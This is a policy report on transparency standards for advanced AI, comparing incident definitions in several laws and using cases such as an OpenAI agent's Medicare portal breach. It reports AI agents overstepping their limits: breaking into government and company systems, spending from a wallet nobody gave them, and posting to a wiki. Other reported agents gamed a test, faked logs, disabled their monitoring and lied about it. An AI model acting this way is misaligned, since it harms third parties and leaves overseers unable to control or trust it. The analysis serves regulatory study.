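# Transparency Standards for Advanced AI Incidents: Reporting Incidents, Governance and Financial Incentives

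## The three kinds of disclosure and why they are asked for

A transparency standard for advanced AI sets out what the companies building the most capable AI systems must disclose to governments, to the people their systems affect and to the public. It can cover incidents, governance arrangements and financial incentives. Incidents are events in which an AI system caused harm or could have done so. Governance arrangements determine who owns a company, who appoints its board and who can approve or stop a model. Financial incentives are anything of monetary value that a person or company gains or loses by a decision about safety or disclosure. By late 2026 a few jurisdictions had rules on incidents, and a breach of an Australian government website had pushed another government towards them.

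In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as browsing or running code. This one lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the agency Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this chronology, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

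OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company said were billions of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. The agency did not notice the email until it checked the inbox the next afternoon. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the Prime Minister's office heard of it nine days after the email. The first message came 83 days after the breach: up to 54 days before OpenAI had recorded the case, and at least 29 in which it knew and had not told the agency. A duty to report would mainly shorten those 29 days, since it does little about a breach the developer has not yet noticed. The choice of inbox explains at most about a day and a half of the nine days on the government's side. The rest passed between Services Australia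 seeing the email and the Prime Minister's office hearing of the vulnerability.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it conceded that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. It had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records, personal information or credentials.

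The breach led to a government inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations in November. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that they call for officials to consider time limits for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but set no rule or start date. The headline of Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) is somewhat firmer than the review. The government does plan a dedicated regulator with "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and legislation may follow in 2027.

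OpenAI's agents had misbehaved elsewhere too. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026. They dated from January to 6 October, but most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed those only months later. In one case, an agent being tested found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and made a payment from it, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In another, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it.

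The count of 19 includes only the cases that OpenAI found and chose to publish. In early September the company acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had found roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German software developers' wiki. An outside catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, 25 of them with elements of both overreach and deception. The catalogue and OpenAI's page use different criteria for including cases, and neither shows how often agents misbehave.

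### What a standard can be

The word "standard" covers documents with very different legal force. A statute binds everyone within its scope, and courts can enforce it. Official guidance explains how an agency interprets the law or what it wants companies to do, usually without creating new duties. A technical standard sets definitions, formats and procedures so that readers can compare companies' reports. It binds a company only when a law or contract refers to it, or when the company agrees to follow it. A voluntary code is a promise that a company or industry makes about its own conduct.

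OpenAI's disclosure framework of September 2026 is a voluntary code. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, it covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. These categories are sensible, and legislators could reasonably borrow them, but OpenAI decides which events fall under them and can change the framework.

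In the United States, the voluntary code covers disclosures that the law mostly does not require. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad legal requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Existing duties apply to particular consequences: a leak of personal data, a cybersecurity incident that matters to a listed company's investors, or an injury in a regulated industry. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may therefore have no clear duty to tell anyone. According to OpenAI, the Medicare breach leaked no personal information, so a US-style breach-notification law would probably not have applied either.

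Most proposals apply only to frontier developers, which are companies such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Each law sets its own threshold, based on the computing power used to train a model or on the company's revenue. California's SB 53, which later sections examine, sets a revenue threshold of $500 million for its disclosure duties on risk assessment, Merken and Scarcella report.

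### How incidents, control and money connect

A developer's incident report describes what happened. Governance disclosure identifies who could have prevented it, and incentive disclosure states what those people stood to gain or lose.

Suppose a developer reports that an agent escaped its test environment because an engineer had switched off monitoring to save computing time. The report gives the immediate cause, but to judge whether the same thing will happen again, a reader also needs to know who had the authority to insist on monitoring, whether that person answers to a safety committee or to the head of product, and whether their bonus depended on the launch date. If it did, a new rule telling engineers to leave monitoring on may not last beyond the next deadline.

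Engineers can often repair a fault without knowing who owns or controls the AI company involved. Services Australia did not need to know who sits on OpenAI's board to close the hole in its portal. Control and money matter more for the choices around the fault, such as whether to run an agent without the usual safeguards, how much to spend on monitoring it, and when to tell the people affected. The 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email may have been one person's decision, several people's, or nobody's. Each possibility calls for a different correction, and a technical account of the breach cannot show which one occurred.

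Financial incentives can also affect incident reports, because the developer usually holds the logs, writes the first account and decides how serious the event was. Readers who know that the company was about to raise money or launch a product at the time can judge that account more carefully.

A company reports an incident after it happens, often under time pressure and without many of the facts. Governance and incentive disclosures cover ownership, voting rights and pay, which a company can publish once and update when they change. A legislature could therefore require these disclosures before anyone has agreed on what counts as an AI incident.

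### Learning from failures and assigning responsibility

People want incident reports for two conflicting purposes: safety learning, which means preventing the next failure, and accountability, which means establishing who is responsible and imposing correction or penalty. After the Medicare breach, a security engineer would want to know how the agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password, and why no monitor caught it for weeks, while a prime minister facing parliament would want to know who is to blame.

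*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. It concludes that one system can in theory serve both learning and accountability, but that such systems are rare because the two purposes favour opposite designs. Learning depends on candid reports, especially of events that outsiders would not otherwise have discovered. If the agency that receives a voluntary report can also fine the sender, the sender has a reason to keep quiet or to have a lawyer write the report.

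One remedy is a safe harbour, in which the authority promises, within stated limits, not to use a prompt and candid report to punish whoever made it. Another is to build separate systems, and Wei and Heim sketch two. One is a voluntary channel for sharing information, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The other lets citizens report harm, and their reports trigger audits.

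Because the channels are separate, a company could send everything embarrassing through the protected one and leave the public one nearly empty. A safe harbour also can't do much once an event is public, as the Medicare breach became within weeks of OpenAI's email. The argument for protection is strongest for events that caused no harm and that only the developer knows about.

### Seven design choices

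Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions, starting with its purpose, on which much of the rest depends. An FAA-style voluntary programme is meant to help people learn from incidents, while a complaints channel that leads to audits is meant to hold people accountable.

The actors who submit and receive reports may be companies, employees, users, victims, outside researchers or governments. The American system for pesticides takes reports from farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories, hospitals, most state governments and several federal agencies. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, from pilots to airport staff. Extra channels add information. In the FAA's database of aircraft collisions with wildlife, staff of its air traffic arm supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that had already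 come in from elsewhere. The wiki episode is evidence that extra channels would help with AI too, since outsiders uncovered it. The choice of recipient also matters. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal, for example, went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.

Incidents may involve safety, rights or security. A chatbot that helps a user plan an attack raises a safety problem, and one that violates someone's civil liberties raises a rights problem. In a security incident, as Wei and Heim use the term, an outsider compromises the AI system. The Medicare breach does not fit these categories well. It was a security incident for Services Australia, but the AI system was the intruder rather than the target, and for OpenAI it was a safety failure. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" in the agency's server, which was accurate but gave the reader little reason to alert a minister.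 Some authorities now class such events separately as control incidents, in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight.

The fourth dimension is how far a risk has materialised. A hazard is a condition that could lead to an incident once a system is exposed to the world, such as an agent's tendency to look for ways around access controls. Connecting that agent to the live internet creates what Wei and Heim call a situation. If the agent then does something that could have caused harm but did not, the event is a near miss, and if it does cause harm, the event is a harm event. The failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare looks like a near miss. Whether reading non-public files on the Medicare server counts as harm depends on the definition, and the legal definitions differ.

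Disclosure can be voluntary, as with OpenAI's disclosures page, or mandatory. The European Union's AI Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported to national regulators, and a Chinese regulation of August 2023 requires providers of generative AI to report illegal content to the government. In July 2025, the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

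Reporters may be named, known only to the recipient, or anonymous. OpenAI publishes its cases under its own name, while an employee who fears losing their job might speak only if the regulator keeps their name confidential. Anonymity is harder to provide for companies, because a detailed account of a frontier model's behaviour could have come from only a handful of developers, whereas aviation has many thousands of potential reporters.

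Finally, the recipient of a report can share it within the industry, publish it, audit the company or take regulatory action. In dam safety, for example, the National Performance on Dams Program shares information through a real-time notification database and a directory of incidents, which has material from federal programmes, engineers, professional organisations and private collections. Independent AI incident databases also collect reports, but Wei and Heim find that these databases lack support from industry and government and often lack the detail needed to draw safety lessons.

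These dimensions make a good checklist, and if a legislator leaves one open, someone else will decide it. But Wei and Heim mostly record the designs that nine established industries arrived at. Those designs show what an industry can tolerate, and are only indirect evidence of what would prevent harm from AI.

### From a 2024 proposal to state law

The current American laws grew out of California Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a contested AI safety bill. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance and alignment researcher at OpenAI, continued to disagree about the bill, but they agreed that the public could not deliberate about a technology whose builders no longer published their research. Their joint proposal appeared in October 2024 as the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*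 (2024).

Ball and Kokotajlo asked developers to announce when they first observe a major new capability, to publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, and to publish their safety cases, which are their arguments that a model will behave as intended or at least not cause a catastrophe. They also asked for whistleblower protections. They wanted the public to know what developers were building before anything had gone wrong. None of these requests is for incident, governance or incentive disclosure, but one of their arguments could also support incident reporting. When a developer publishes how a model ought to behave, users can tell unintended behaviour from intended, and researchers can collect the unintended cases.

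Newsom had meanwhile asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, for advice on governing the technology. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published that June, endorsed no bill but offered eight principles. One supported incident reporting, which the report called adverse event reporting, on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. Others called for whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation, and thresholds that lawmakers can revise as the technology changes. The report listed data acquisition, safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release as areas where information was lacking, but did not include ownership or pay.

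California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, later in 2025. New York, with its RAISE Act, and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. California and New York require a report when a "critical safety incident" occurs.

### The objection to compulsory disclosure

Opponents of mandatory disclosure argue that it would burden companies and leak secrets, and that it is dangerous to write rules before anyone understands the technology.

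The burden of reporting is the easiest problem to contain. Thresholds exempt small companies, and Bommasani and colleagues urge states to harmonise their laws so that developers don't have to fill in a different form for each state. Filling in the form is a minor cost for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. Judging by OpenAI's review of billions of runs, finding the incidents may be expensive, but a developer that runs agents on the open internet arguably should be looking for them anyway.

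Disclosure that could reveal secrets needs more care. Ball and Kokotajlo's Foundation for American Innovation proposal would have a developer disclose that it had reached a capability, but not how, and would allow redactions in published safety cases. Incident reports are harder to treat this way because others learn from how an incident happened, and an attacker may be able to use the same details. Information Age reported from tabled messages that in September 2026 government staff in Canberra worried OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready. A standard can address this by requiring a confidential report to the affected party and the authorities first, and publication after the repair. This concern applies less to governance disclosure, since knowing who appoints a board doesn't help an attacker break into a server.

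In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) accept the worry about premature rules. They describe a dilemma in which a government that acts early may entrench ineffective policy, while one that waits may leave society exposed to serious risks. To resolve it, they turn to the approach that the California Report had named "trust but verify". The law relies on developers, who hold most of the expertise, to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it gives public bodies the power to check developers' claims. On this view, a government that does not yet know what other rules to pass should pass a disclosure law, because the reports supply the evidence for later rules.

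Readers might also want to know about the incentives of the Carnegie report's own contributors. According to its contributor notes, Cuéllar, who co-led the California Report and helped write this one, now works at Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on this one, now works at OpenAI. Both finished their part before moving. Their moves do not make the argument wrong, but knowing about them helps readers weigh it.

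"Trust but verify" is a good reply to the objection that regulation is premature, but a disclosure rule can entrench mistakes too. If its definition of an incident leaves out some class of event, the evidence for later rules will leave it out as well. The approach also depends on verification. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki episode until outside researchers had pieced it together from the site's edit history, and no public body helped find it. Ziosi and colleagues themselves call SB 53 a first step, and write that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information on serious incidents.

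## What counts as an AI incident

US federal guidance from October 2026 defines a control incident by how the system behaved, while California's law defines a critical safety incident mostly by harm. The Medicare breach would count as a control incident, because OpenAI's agent broke into the portal without being told to, but almost certainly not as a critical safety incident. The breach injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI.

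### Harm as the trigger

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly wealthy democracies, wrote the definition that many databases and proposals now build on. Its experts and policymakers deliberated for more than 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, the organisation's own account. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates actual harm from potential harm. An AI incident involves actual harm. It is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

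- injury to a person or group, or harm to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The OECD calls worse cases "serious AI incidents" and "AI disasters", and it calls cases where harm is only potential "AI hazards". A serious hazard is one that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster, according to the OECD wording reproduced in techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*. An OECD hazard can be an event as well as a condition, so it includes near misses, which Wei and Heim count as incidents.

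The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" has a similar structure but sets a higher bar. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A power cut that engineers repair by the evening might not qualify, because the disruption must be irreversible. Near misses do not count. A breach of fundamental-rights obligations is the closest to an exception, because it can happen without anyone being injured.

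*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these definitions with others in use. Most of those written for policy require harm to have happened. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes "near harm" and alleged harm. A catalogue can use a broad definition because nobody is fined for a missing entry, but a legal definition has to be one that an engineer can apply when the event happens.

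### Four limbs in three states

California's SB 53 requires reports only of "critical safety incidents". The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Weights: someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results. (Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs.)
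- Catastrophe: harm results because a "catastrophic risk" has materialised.
- Loss of control: people lose control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

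A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in "a single incident". The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or extortion without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

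Only the deception criterion depends on the model's behaviour, and it also refers to catastrophic risk. The thresholds for harm are uneven. A single broken arm is enough if a loss of control caused it, but property damage must exceed $1 billion. A developer would not have to report an agent that did $900 million of damage to other companies' computers, so long as the agent hurt nobody and did not deceive the developer. The reporting duty applies to every developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the developer meets the $500 million revenue threshold.

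The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required companies to report thefts of model weights, or unauthorised changes to them, that could lead to safety risks. An edit of 5 September limited this to cases of injury or death, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. A legislative analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the narrowing of incident categories to actual harm among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. The narrower requirement is hard to apply because someone who steals a model's weights can train its safeguards away and use it anywhere, and the developer may never learn whether anyone died as a result.

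An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which could include a theft with no victims yet. The amended act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's four-part definition instead. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats the four-part definition almost word for word. It takes effect on the same day, though many of its duties begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

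The three states differ in their deadlines and in how sure a developer must be before it has to report. In California, the duty begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, which Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets as requiring that one has definitely happened. In New York and Illinois, facts that support a "reasonable belief" are enough. This makes it harder for a company to delay a report by prolonging its investigation, but it does not expand the list of reportable events. In all three states, a developer that reasonably believes its model's weights were stolen does not have to report the theft if it has no reason to think anyone was hurt.

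### Behaviour as the trigger

The federal definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It offers voluntary advice to organisations that train or evaluate "super intelligence" (SI) agents, its term for highly capable AI agents. It defines an "SI control incident" as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those measures may be explicit or implicit, but they must serve to define the task's scope or ensure human oversight.

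The definition doesn't require anyone to suffer harm or the event to reach anyone outside the company, which makes it by far the widest of the official definitions for agents. It also depends on two vague words, "significant" and "implicit". The agencies leave severity scoring for future work and advise each organisation to set its own criteria, so for now every developer decides what is "significant". "Implicit" is more useful, because it means a developer cannot dismiss an agent's break-in on the grounds that nobody had written a rule against it. But operators may work out what their implicit policies were only after an agent has violated one.

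The agencies call an event a control incident when the AI system is the source of the problem, and a cybersecurity incident when a computer system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as the Medicare breach was. Some control incidents have no such target, such as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment, contacts outsiders without permission or moves physical machinery. The theft of a model's weights is only a cybersecurity incident if the AI system is the target and did not cause the theft.

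If an incident report describes only the targeted system, people will fix only that system. Services Australia could repair its server, but only OpenAI could correct the agent's tendency to break in, by changing its training, permissions or monitoring.

An agent may also do damage through prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The federal definition excludes such cases because it covers only "uninstructed" actions, meaning those that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. The agencies treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. The exclusion separates prompt injection, which calls for better protection against outside input, from unprompted rule-breaking, which may happen again without an attacker.

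Distinguishing incidents by cause works well for analysis, but less well for deciding whether to report. A company whose server an agent has entered is affected in the same way whether or not an attacker directed the agent. In the first days, the developer may not know the cause, and it would have a reason to blame an attacker. Some incidents will probably have both causes, with an agent following a malicious prompt and then going further than the attacker asked. A reporting standard would do better to require a report based on what the agent did, with the suspected cause included and corrected later if necessary.

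### Four hard cases

The Hugging Face breach is the best-known test case for what counts as an incident. In June and July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test gained unauthorized internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in effect trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. Mission Local reported in September that about 700 agents joined the attack and that METR, a research nonprofit, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the California governor's emergency office, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

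In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

The same month, researchers at Cathedral, a security startup, said their AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral broke the rules for such research.

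The fourth case, in which chatbots may worsen psychosis or mania, has no date. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of these conditions. The estimate does not show how many of them the chatbot made worse. News reports have linked some hospitalisations and deaths to chatbots, but most individual conversations would look minor.

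In the table, only California's answer on Hugging Face comes from officials. The other entries apply each definition's wording to the public facts.

| Case | OECD "AI incident" | EU "serious incident" | "Critical safety incident" (California, New York, Illinois) | Federal "control incident" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | Probably, as harm to property | Unclear: the harm must be "serious" | No, according to California officials; the deception limb is arguable | Yes |
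| OpenAI agents weaken their monitoring | No known harm, so a hazard at most | No | Arguable under the deception limb | Yes, if the weakening was "significant" |
| Cathedral's agents enter Anthropic's systems | Probably, since the use of AI exposed customers' details | Possibly, if the exposure breached obligations that protect fundamental rights | No: no injury, and no access to weights | No: the agents were following instructions |
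| Harm spread over many chatbot users | Yes, as a "series of events", if AI contributed | Only for single cases of death or serious harm, if AI contributed | No: there is no "single incident" | No: no agent overstepped its operator's limits |

Whether the Hugging Face breach counts as an incident under California law is less obvious than Snow's remark suggests. Agents that fake their activity logs are arguably using a deceptive technique against their developer's monitoring. The breach happened during an evaluation, but the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", and OpenAI was testing cybersecurity skills, not whether agents would deceive it. The remaining condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk". A company could argue in good faith that the agents were only trying to get test answers, while a regulator could argue that the phrase is meant to cover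 cases like hundreds of agents breaking into another company together. The developer makes this judgement first, and if it decides the condition isn't met, the state may never get to judge the case itself.

The emergency office told Mission Local that lawmakers never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. That is a fair reason to leave out the Cathedral intrusion, in which an attacker used AI against an AI company, but a weaker reason to leave out the Hugging Face incident, in which the developer's own agents carried out the attack.

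*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, calling it "entirely foreseeable" given the company's poor security practices. The suit blames a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). The state therefore sued over an event that fell below the threshold for a confidential report to the state. Bonta was able to sue without such a report only because the breach had become public.

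OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The company also notified EU authorities of the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* by the research organisation GovAI. The notification does not prove that the breach was a "serious incident", since a company can notify out of caution.

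### How escalation criteria perform on real incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether written criteria pick out the incidents that matter. Their question was slightly different from that of the reporting laws: whether an event needs an international response. Drawing on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, they designed eight criteria and applied them in order:

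1. Causation: was AI a causal factor, and how confident can assessors be of that?
2. Scope: does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Immediate escalation: did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control? If so, the case escalates without proof of harm.
4. Pattern: does the event share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assessors treat them as a cluster.
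5. Harm: has a recognised type of harm occurred, and was it "severe" or "catastrophic", the top two of five levels?
6. Spread: does containing the event require international coordination?
7. Irreversibility: has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted event reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

Each case ends in one of three outcomes: "escalate", which calls for international coordination, "alert", which calls for sharing information or support, or "discard".

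"Transparency Standards for Advanced AI Incidents" applies its criteria to ten documented incidents, five of which qualified for escalation. In one, a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's coding tool for cyber-espionage. In another, users of the chatbot Grok created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other three were psychological harm from chatbots and two disinformation campaigns linked to Russian military intelligence, one of which planted false stories for AI models to learn from.

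Two cases ended in an alert. In one, Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed a database with about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, an AI coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

Under these criteria, the team excluded the remaining three cases: an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to alert authorities about a user's violent conversations before that user carried out a school shooting. It excluded the last because AI had not caused the shooting. That follows from the criteria, but it shows a limit of any definition based on what an AI system caused. The complaint was that the company did not pass on what it knew, which is a matter of transparency.

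The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear. They were harder to apply to harm that builds up gradually. Nobody can say whether one conversation or one image made the difference to one person, so assessors escalated the Grok and chatbot cases only because the pattern criterion allowed them to add many small events together. The team rates the Grok images "severe" or worse in aggregate, but also reports that neither case reached "severe" in any single category on its numerical scale. Both cases scored one level lower in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine those scores, so the decision to escalate depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

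From this exercise and from the text of existing laws, Gomez and colleagues identify four reasons why real incidents go undetected:

- Most triggers wait for confirmed harm, even though the developer may see only the dangerous act and never its result.
- Laws assess each event alone, so a million small harms never add up to a large one.
- Some thresholds are impractical to test. A developer cannot easily read a breach of fundamental-rights obligations off its logs. California's numbers are clear, but a breach that documentably harmed 10,000 users could fall well below them.
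- Some harm has no beginning or end. A law that looks for events will either never notice it or be triggered by it permanently.

For harm of this last kind, they suggest copying banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and escalate when losses exceed it. An AI developer would report when an agreed sign of harm became more frequent than normal. Companies would first have to measure the same things in the same way, which they do not yet do.

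The paper acknowledges that ten incidents is a small sample, and other assessors might have scored them differently. It also applied its own criteria to the incidents, not the EU's or California's, so its findings about those laws rest on reading them. It reads one part of SB 53 too broadly, saying that the provision on model weights covers "death, bodily injury, or property damage" and citing the law's whistleblower provisions. The definition that governs companies' reports omits property damage, so the reporting trigger is even narrower than the paper suggests.

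### Training, evaluation and internal use

A definition of an AI incident that covered only events after a model's public release would miss incidents that begin during internal use. The Hugging Face breach, for example, began inside a developer. Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public heard of it.

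The state laws do cover activity inside the company. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model's development, storage and use as well as its deployment, and the incident form includes a question about whether the event involved internal use. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default.

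But the laws define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A model partway through its first training run, or a smaller experimental one, may not qualify, however it behaves. California and Illinois encourage developers to report critical safety incidents with smaller models, but do not require it. The federal guidance explicitly covers incidents during development, evaluation and use. GovAI wants mandatory regimes to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

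The evaluation exception in the deception limb is justified because developers deliberately set up situations that encourage a model to deceive them, to find out whether it will. If every success in such a test were reportable, regulators would receive many reports about tests working as intended, and developers would have a reason to run fewer tests. But the exception should not extend beyond the test. A standard could exempt only behaviour that the developer set out to provoke and that stayed within the test environment. The Hugging Face breach would not be exempt, because the developer did not set out to provoke it and it did not stay within the test environment.

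### When repeated failures are one incident

Some 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but it would be odd to count each agent's part as a separate incident. The federal definition allows them to be counted together by referring to "one or more" agents, and the OECD's does so by including a "series of events". It is harder to decide whether the same fault counts as a new incident when it recurs months later or in a different product. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to count harm that one model causes to many people or across many separate deployments.

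How incidents are counted has legal consequences wherever a threshold applies to a "single incident". Suppose an agent repeats the same destructive mistake at 30 companies and does $50 million of damage at each. Counted as one incident, the damage totals $1.5 billion and may be reportable in California, whereas 30 separate incidents would each fall far below the threshold. California's SB 53 has no rule for combining incidents, so the developer, which has an obvious interest in the result, is the first to decide how to count them.

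The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) offers an example to follow. It requires banks and other financial firms to combine IT incidents that share a root cause. Its thresholds are also far lower than California's, and include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption, or a financial impact above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues adapt the idea of a shared root cause to AI, where the cause may be a technical problem, a capability of the model, or the context in which people use it.

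A workable rule for AI would treat failures with the same cause as one incident and require the report to state how often the failure occurred and how many people or organisations it affected. The developer would update the report with new cases. If the failure recurred after the developer had declared it fixed, that should count as a new incident, because it shows the fix didn't work. The rule's weakness is that developers often don't know the root cause at first, so they would have to group cases provisionally by what the system did.

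### For and against a trigger based on behaviour

One argument for making dangerous behaviour reportable, even when it causes no harm, is that harm can depend on luck. An agent that breaks into a server may find public statistics or patients' records, depending on the server. If only harm is reportable, regulators won't learn about equally dangerous agents that happened to find nothing valuable.

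Developers are also better placed to see a model's behaviour than any harm it causes. They hold the logs of what the model did, but any injury happens to someone else, perhaps months later. Gomez and colleagues point out that the developer often can't tell whether a harm threshold has been crossed, and that the people who could tell don't know about the original event. Public health authorities solved a similar problem by listing diseases that must be reported. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report a case of smallpox at once, without waiting to see how many people catch it.

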